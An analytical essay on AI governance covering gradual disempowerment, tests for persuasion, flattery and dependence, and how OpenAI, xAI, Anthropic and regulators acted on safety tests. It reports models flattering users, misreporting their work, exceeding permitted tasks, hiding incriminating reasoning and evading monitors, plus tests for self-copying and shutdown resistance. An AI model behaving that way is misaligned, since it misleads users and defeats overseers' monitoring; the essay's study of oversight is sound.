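Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment or website. The email may contain only a reminder of a close deadline and a request to open a file. A model that writes it can't check whether the file is a report or a virus. To never help with phishing, it would have to refuse to write ordinary work emails as well. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as software that scans incoming email.

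Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument is weaker for many other kinds of failure. Applying it to gradual disempowerment goes beyond what they claimed, but the reasoning fits that case well. For example, when a model processes a benefit claim, nothing in the claim shows whether the country still has officials who could overrule the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also more optimistic that society can adapt. Email filters took a couple of decades to become good, and they expect society to adapt to other misuse in similar ways, though with some losses. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident because AI may be changing the institutions that would have to organise the adaptation.

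A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to ruling out either approach, because some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the wider system or setting, and people have to judge each case. The disagreement is fairly small, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say testing models is useful, especially as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

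Most of the work of managing the risk of gradual loss of control probably has to happen outside the model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces how different AI disasters might unfold and finds no single system or event behind gradual loss of control. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to come later and address how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

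In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann take a similar position. They see value in understanding the dynamics of gradual disempowerment and discussing how to keep "meaningful human control over institutions". Their section on assessing loss of control has much more specific suggestions for models that act on their own, such as measuring whether they can copy themselves or resist being shut down, but it proposes no pre-release test for gradual loss of control.

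Elsewhere they warn that AI may interact with social, economic and political structures to create risks that evaluations of individual systems miss. They suggest introducing AI in stages, as researchers do with new drugs, from small controlled trials to ordinary use. Such a trial could show that a chatbot makes some users more isolated, but not what happens to a government's tax revenue when every company adopts AI.

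### Measuring persuasion, flattery and dependence

Even if no test of a model can show that a country is losing control, tests may detect traits that would make that loss more likely. Persuasiveness is an obvious candidate. Testers can ask people for their opinion on an issue, have them discuss it with a model, and then ask again. A comparison group talks to the model about something else. If the first group's opinions change much more, the model is persuasive, at least on that issue and for those people.

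Kulveit and colleagues want a broad set of tests, covering how well models can influence people's emotions, write persuasive prose and create new ideologies. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest building a bot that can hold a long political conversation, to find out what a propagandist could do with one.

Testers would have to measure changes in opinion, because checking a model's answers for falsehoods would miss much of their effect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading social media posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A very persuasive model would not necessarily weaken democracy, because the effect depends on who uses it, how many people listen and whether they hear other views.

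Flattery is easier to measure in a single model. A tester can show the model a poor business plan, first as a stranger's work and then as the user's own, and see whether the model rates it more highly the second time. Emotional dependence takes longer to study because it develops over many conversations. In March 2025, OpenAI published the results of a four-week randomised trial on how a chatbot's design affects users' emotional responses to it. A developer could run a trial of that length before a major release, but four weeks may be too short for a strong attachment to form.

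### The flattery that OpenAI missed

OpenAI missed a chance to catch sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, when it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the version it released on 25 April flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

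OpenAI had used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. The company initially said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy being told that a reckless plan is brilliant, give the answer a thumbs-up and regret it a month later. A test that asks people which of two answers they prefer could have the same flaw.

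Casper and Mindermann use the case of GPT-4o's flattery to show that testing tends to underestimate the worst a model can do. But flattery is a trait of a single model, and a tester who looked for it would have had a good chance of finding it. The case therefore supports more testing for flattery, including before each update. A test at GPT-4o's original launch would not have been enough, because the model had received five major updates in ChatGPT by early May 2025 (Willison, 2025).

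OpenAI could also correct the problem quickly because many people noticed it at once and the company could restore an earlier version. A government that had spent fifteen years replacing its officials with AI could not undo the change that way.

### Warnings in forum posts

People were becoming emotionally involved with GPT-4o before the flattering update. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main forum on Reddit between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost a year before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

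Dai and colleagues then asked how soon somebody could have noticed. They designed a monitoring system that sorts posts into topics and checks each day whether a chosen topic has become clearly more common than before. An ordinary statistical test repeated every day will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, so they used a type of test that keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a set level, here 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

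When they ran the system on the old posts in date order, it raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024. Casper and Mindermann say such signals appeared nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on attachment and emotional dependence. The alert did come almost six months before the public reaction to GPT-4o's flattery, but Dai and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* article about chatbots and therapy from 25 October, four days before the alert. OpenAI had also mentioned emotional reliance as a possible concern in August 2024. The forum data added evidence of a sustained rise when most coverage still relied on individual stories.

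Nobody received this alert at the time, and the researchers knew from hindsight that therapy was worth watching. The system also needed a good description of the topic. With topics learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it never raised an alert about therapy, because the early description didn't fit the later posts closely enough. A live system might have raised the alert later or tracked the wrong topic.

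It is also hard to tell from such posts whether people are worse off. One in five posts about therapy alone also described ChatGPT's positive effect on the writer's life. Reddit users are younger and more often male than the general population, and people tend to post about what is new or upsetting. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) examined another 2,428 posts from smaller online communities, but it also relied on people who chose to write about their experiences.

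Companies have records of what everyone does with their chatbots, which avoids that problem. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With 500 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

Message counts can also understate how much a habit matters to people. In September 2025, OpenAI's economists reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But when the company replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August, at least 406 of 1,332 forum posts complaining about the change (30.5%) involved emotional attachment or support. Dai and colleagues see this as a sign that the effect on people was larger than the usage figures implied.

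All of this evidence concerns emotional dependence, which is only one possible part of gradual disempowerment. A person can be very fond of a chatbot and still vote, work and argue with officials as before.

### Reasons to doubt the scenario

Some critics think the larger process is unlikely, or at least that those who warn of it have left out important steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues assumes AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. It makes the same criticism of a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse.

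That assumption is questionable because AI needs data centres, electricity, investors and paying customers. If millions of people lost their incomes, sales might fall, investors might withdraw and angry voters might elect a government that restricted AI. Any of these could slow AI progress before people lost most of their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this criticism. Countries compete, so one that restricts AI may fall behind others that don't. Businesses could also buy from each other as consumers spend less. In the milder scenario, people are comfortable and the economy is growing, so no crisis interrupts progress. The criticism is therefore more convincing against a sudden collapse or mass poverty than against a slow loss of influence in a rich country.

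Critics can also point out that machines have taken over a great deal of work since 1900, yet labour's share of the American economy has stayed close to 60% because people moved into new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may be able to do the new jobs too. This depends on whether AI can replace people at nearly all mental work or only at large parts of it, which nobody has yet established.

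### What to measure after release

Data from the next few years could help settle this, but only if researchers choose measures on which the two sides expect different results. Average wages are a poor choice because several years of rising wages would be consistent with both views. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over all the work.

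Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence over the economy, culture and politics separately. The table includes several of their suggestions. It also includes the share of tax that people pay, a measure that follows from their argument about governments.

| Measure | Change that would support the worry | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | A long fall, with too few new jobs to reverse it | A few large companies gaining market power |
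| Share of tax revenue from people's wages and spending | A steady fall as AI profits supply more | Voters choosing to tax companies more |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | A rise, with people rarely changing the outcome | People delegating only what they can easily check |
| Complexity of laws, and AI's part in drafting them | Legislators needing AI to understand what they pass | Laws becoming longer for older reasons |
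| Number and depth of people's relationships with AI | People withdrawing from friends and civic life | Lonely people finding company they lacked |

No single measure would be conclusive, but several moving together for years would be hard to dismiss. For example, a fall in labour's share of income would be more worrying if governments were also becoming less responsive to voters.

Researchers could also measure whether people can still reverse a decision to rely on AI. For example, a benefits agency could switch off its AI system for a week each year and record how many claims its staff process without it. If the number fell every year, the agency would be losing the ability to take back control, however accurate the system was. Scientists meeting in Venice in 2024 suggested reporting on how much critical systems depend on AI, and that reporting could include exercises like this.

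Statistics offices already collect figures on income and tax. Information about how decisions are made is harder to get because it is spread across the companies and agencies that use AI. The anonymised usage data that AI companies promised in New Delhi may show what people ask a model to do, but it won't show whether anyone at an agency still reads the answer before acting on it.

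## Whether test results change what developers do

A test protects people only if a bad result leads someone to delay the model, restrict it or improve its safeguards. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had looked into a warning and let the test continue.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often test results change what developers do. A company that adds safeguards after a test might have added them anyway, and one that releases a model on schedule may have found nothing worrying. The most informative cases are those where a company got a worrying result and either made a sacrifice in response or carried on regardless.

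### From a score to a decision

OpenAI staff compile a model's test results into one report and describe the planned protections in another. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company, which recommends the safeguards the model needs. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The board can reverse it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review by SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. But the leadership can also decide without the advisory group.

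Under Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, similar reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job included approving model releases. The two shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Amazon's testers report to senior leaders when a model exceeds a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found no formal reporting of this kind in the frameworks of xAI or Cohere.

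A procedure like OpenAI's could still fail at several points. If the testers of Alder, the invented model, had stopped at its early score of 31, below the threshold of 40, the advisory group would have had no reason to ask for more safeguards and the board would have had no decision to reverse. The same would be true if the company had set its threshold at 50, above Alder's final score of 43. Even with an accurate score and a sensible threshold, executives make the final decision, and they also have a launch date to meet and competitors to worry about.

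### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is one of the best-documented cases of a company responding to a test. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

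In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped from a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. It warned other customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

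OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had begun monitoring the model for misbehaviour whenever outside customers used it with tools, which took significant computing power. The *Safety overview* also described this safeguard as weakened because Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when OpenAI told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests.

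The test result clearly affected who could use Astra's hacking abilities. It is harder to say how much of the delay it caused, because in August OpenAI cited both the early evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI had just harmed another business and might have become more careful whatever its next model scored.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had also restricted the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, earlier in the year. OpenAI went further in November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that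 the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. This is good evidence that the tests had some influence, since a company would not normally make a new product worse for paying customers.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

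The decision came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a new model the same day and that OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference.

This is the clearest public example of a test stopping a model's release. However, OpenAI's stated reasons concerned the model's propensities, so the case does not show that a company would hold back a model because of its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level a few weeks earlier, after adding safeguards. Filters can block requests for help with hacking, but they are less useful against a model that misleads its users about ordinary work.

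Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving its predecessor. According to the new system card, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

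OpenAI cited poor reporting to users as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public accounts don't give a passing score. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the new model passed the tests that the old one failed, or whether OpenAI lowered its standard after two months without a release. OpenAI told Infobae and other readers of the system card that it was still investigating why the models left things out.

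The tests led to some changes before the launch. Early versions of the GPT-6.2 models were easier to trick into breaking their rules than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company released at its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. Before expanding its own staff's use of the model, OpenAI set up a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting these results plainly but doubts that its precautions would be enough if the danger were serious.

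### Promises that companies weakened or broke

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a much weaker response to its own thresholds. Its draft safety framework set specific levels of dangerous capability. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's levels for cyberattack, and the final framework it published in August no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a report on a model's abilities and tests, although its framework promised to share test results.

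Stelling and colleagues describe this case but don't claim that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them. The company may have had other reasons. However, the thresholds no longer applied once xAI published the final version, so customers and governments could not hold the company to them.

Google faced a dispute in 2025 over its reporting of safety tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a report is late, people may already be relying on a model before anyone outside the company can examine the evidence. OpenAI did better with its Astra models, publishing the GPT-6 system card and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it launched each model. Outsiders who disagreed with the company's judgement could still object only after the release.

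Anthropic's policy had included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

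A reasonable argument for this change is that if one careful company pauses and its rivals don't, less careful companies will soon have the most advanced models, and the pause may achieve little. But leading developers usually have close competitors, so a company that pauses only when it is well ahead will rarely have to. The new policy no longer requires a pause when competitors are close, which is when the old pledge would have been most useful.

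Other companies also judge risk partly by what their competitors have done. If one developer releases a model that gives some help with biological weapons, a second can argue that its own model adds little danger because attackers can already use the first. If a third reasons the same way, standards could fall across the industry without any company feeling responsible. Stelling and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend that companies publish a record of every change to their frameworks, with the reasons for it.

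Such a record would also help companies that have good reasons for revising their policies. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the April 2025 revision strengthened the requirements for reducing risk. A reader with both versions and an explanation of each change could judge whether that was true.

### Who kept the Seoul promise to publish

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments published the safety frameworks they had promised. Stelling and colleagues report that 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu still had not done so by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number of missing frameworks at eight, including those of all three Chinese signatories.

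The difference comes from IBM and Samsung. METR reports that IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published one for AI that runs on devices such as phones. If neither company counts as having kept the promise, eight companies broke it.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to do

A company can also keep the promise with a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues measured how much each of the twelve published frameworks required by scoring it from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. One or two researchers scored each framework, and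 two others reviewed the scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Finding risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
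| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median score was only 18%, but the standard is deliberately high, based on aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with a hypothetical company that combined the best commitment any AI company has already made on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

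The frameworks did relatively well on procedures for deciding whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50%, so most have said something about who decides and on what basis. But all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tend to use words such as "severe" without saying how likely or how large a harm would have to be. At such a company, the right people might receive Alder's results on time and still have no agreed standard for judging them.

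The ranking is less reliable than the general picture. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. Another review, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but gave Meta only 5%, partly because it also covered research and published test reports. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks' text, so a company that made detailed promises and broke them could outscore one with good habits and a vague policy. Anthropic's score is also for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

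There is less evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the expert review, cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

An outside reviewer could check compliance more directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends such reviews and names Anthropic and G42 as companies that had promised to commission them. G42 committed to an audit every year. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. In Alder's case, a reviewer with that limited task could confirm that the company had written a report on the model's abilities, but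 would not have to judge whether the testers should have tried harder.

### What outside testers can see and publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British and American government institutes found safety problems in models, which developers then fixed before release. As outside testers, the institutes had less reason than the developers' own staff to overlook problems that might delay a launch.

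Most outside evaluators have far less influence. As of December 2025, they usually had the same access to a model as ordinary users. Those with more access worked under separate confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence when the evaluators tested, what they examined and what they published. System cards sometimes did not even name the outside testers, so readers could not ask them what they had found.

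None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI review promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression, and all twelve scored 0% on this criterion. A developer that can hold back a bad report has much less to fear from testing, and the public can't tell a model that passed every outside test from one whose worst results the developer withheld.

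A short testing period can also limit the results. Apollo Research, for example, had GPT-6 Astra for three days, less than twice the length of the model's typical attack on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. In three days, a tester could have run many attempts at once but could not have studied the results and then rerun the whole test with better tools. Companies also often update a model after its release without giving outside testers access to the new version.

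Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and safety decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. The first roughly matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and make them rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do this.

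They would also have auditors set conditions under which their findings expire. For example, an audit of Alder might stop being valid as soon as the company gave the model new tools. This would prevent a company from relying on an old result after changing the system.

Auditors need to be independent of the companies they examine, which is likely to be difficult in AI. Brundage and colleagues point to financial scandals such as Enron, where the auditors earned much of their income from a few large clients. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so an auditor that lost one as a client might lose a large share of its business. Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose their financial ties to auditors, and researchers to look for other ways of paying for audits. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from a larger market for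 audits, but the financial precedents support their concern about independence.

### What governments can compel

In the United States, the most prominent national agreement about these problems is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

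The accord addresses gaps that the SaferAI review found. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia had all scored 0% for internal audit, and only OpenAI among the six companies had scored above 25% for board oversight of risk. But no court can enforce the accord, so a company that signed it would break no law by never appointing an auditor.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. Suppose the company behind Alder takes in $20 billion a year. It would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a single fine would cost it much less than delaying a major release by a day. The law also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because it is much easier to catch a company breaking a promise to test for a named danger by a certain date than a promise to test "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves it unclear what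 counts as a violation. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, which could make it easier to find out whether companies are keeping their promises.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked a judge to stop the company from deploying new models without outside verification of their safety, Asianet Newsable reports. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

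The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder's developer, 3% would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. A company might accept that fine to beat a rival, but an order keeping its model out of the European market would be harder to ignore.

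The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the developers' obligations had applied for a year before the Commission could impose these fines. Enforcement began on 24 August, when the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to society. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have their documents ready. The developers his firm represents had found the office very cooperative until then.

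The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has set up a channel for whistleblowers. The channel could be especially useful for revealing that a company ignored test results, because often only its employees know what a test found and how managers responded. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had fined any developer of a general-purpose model.
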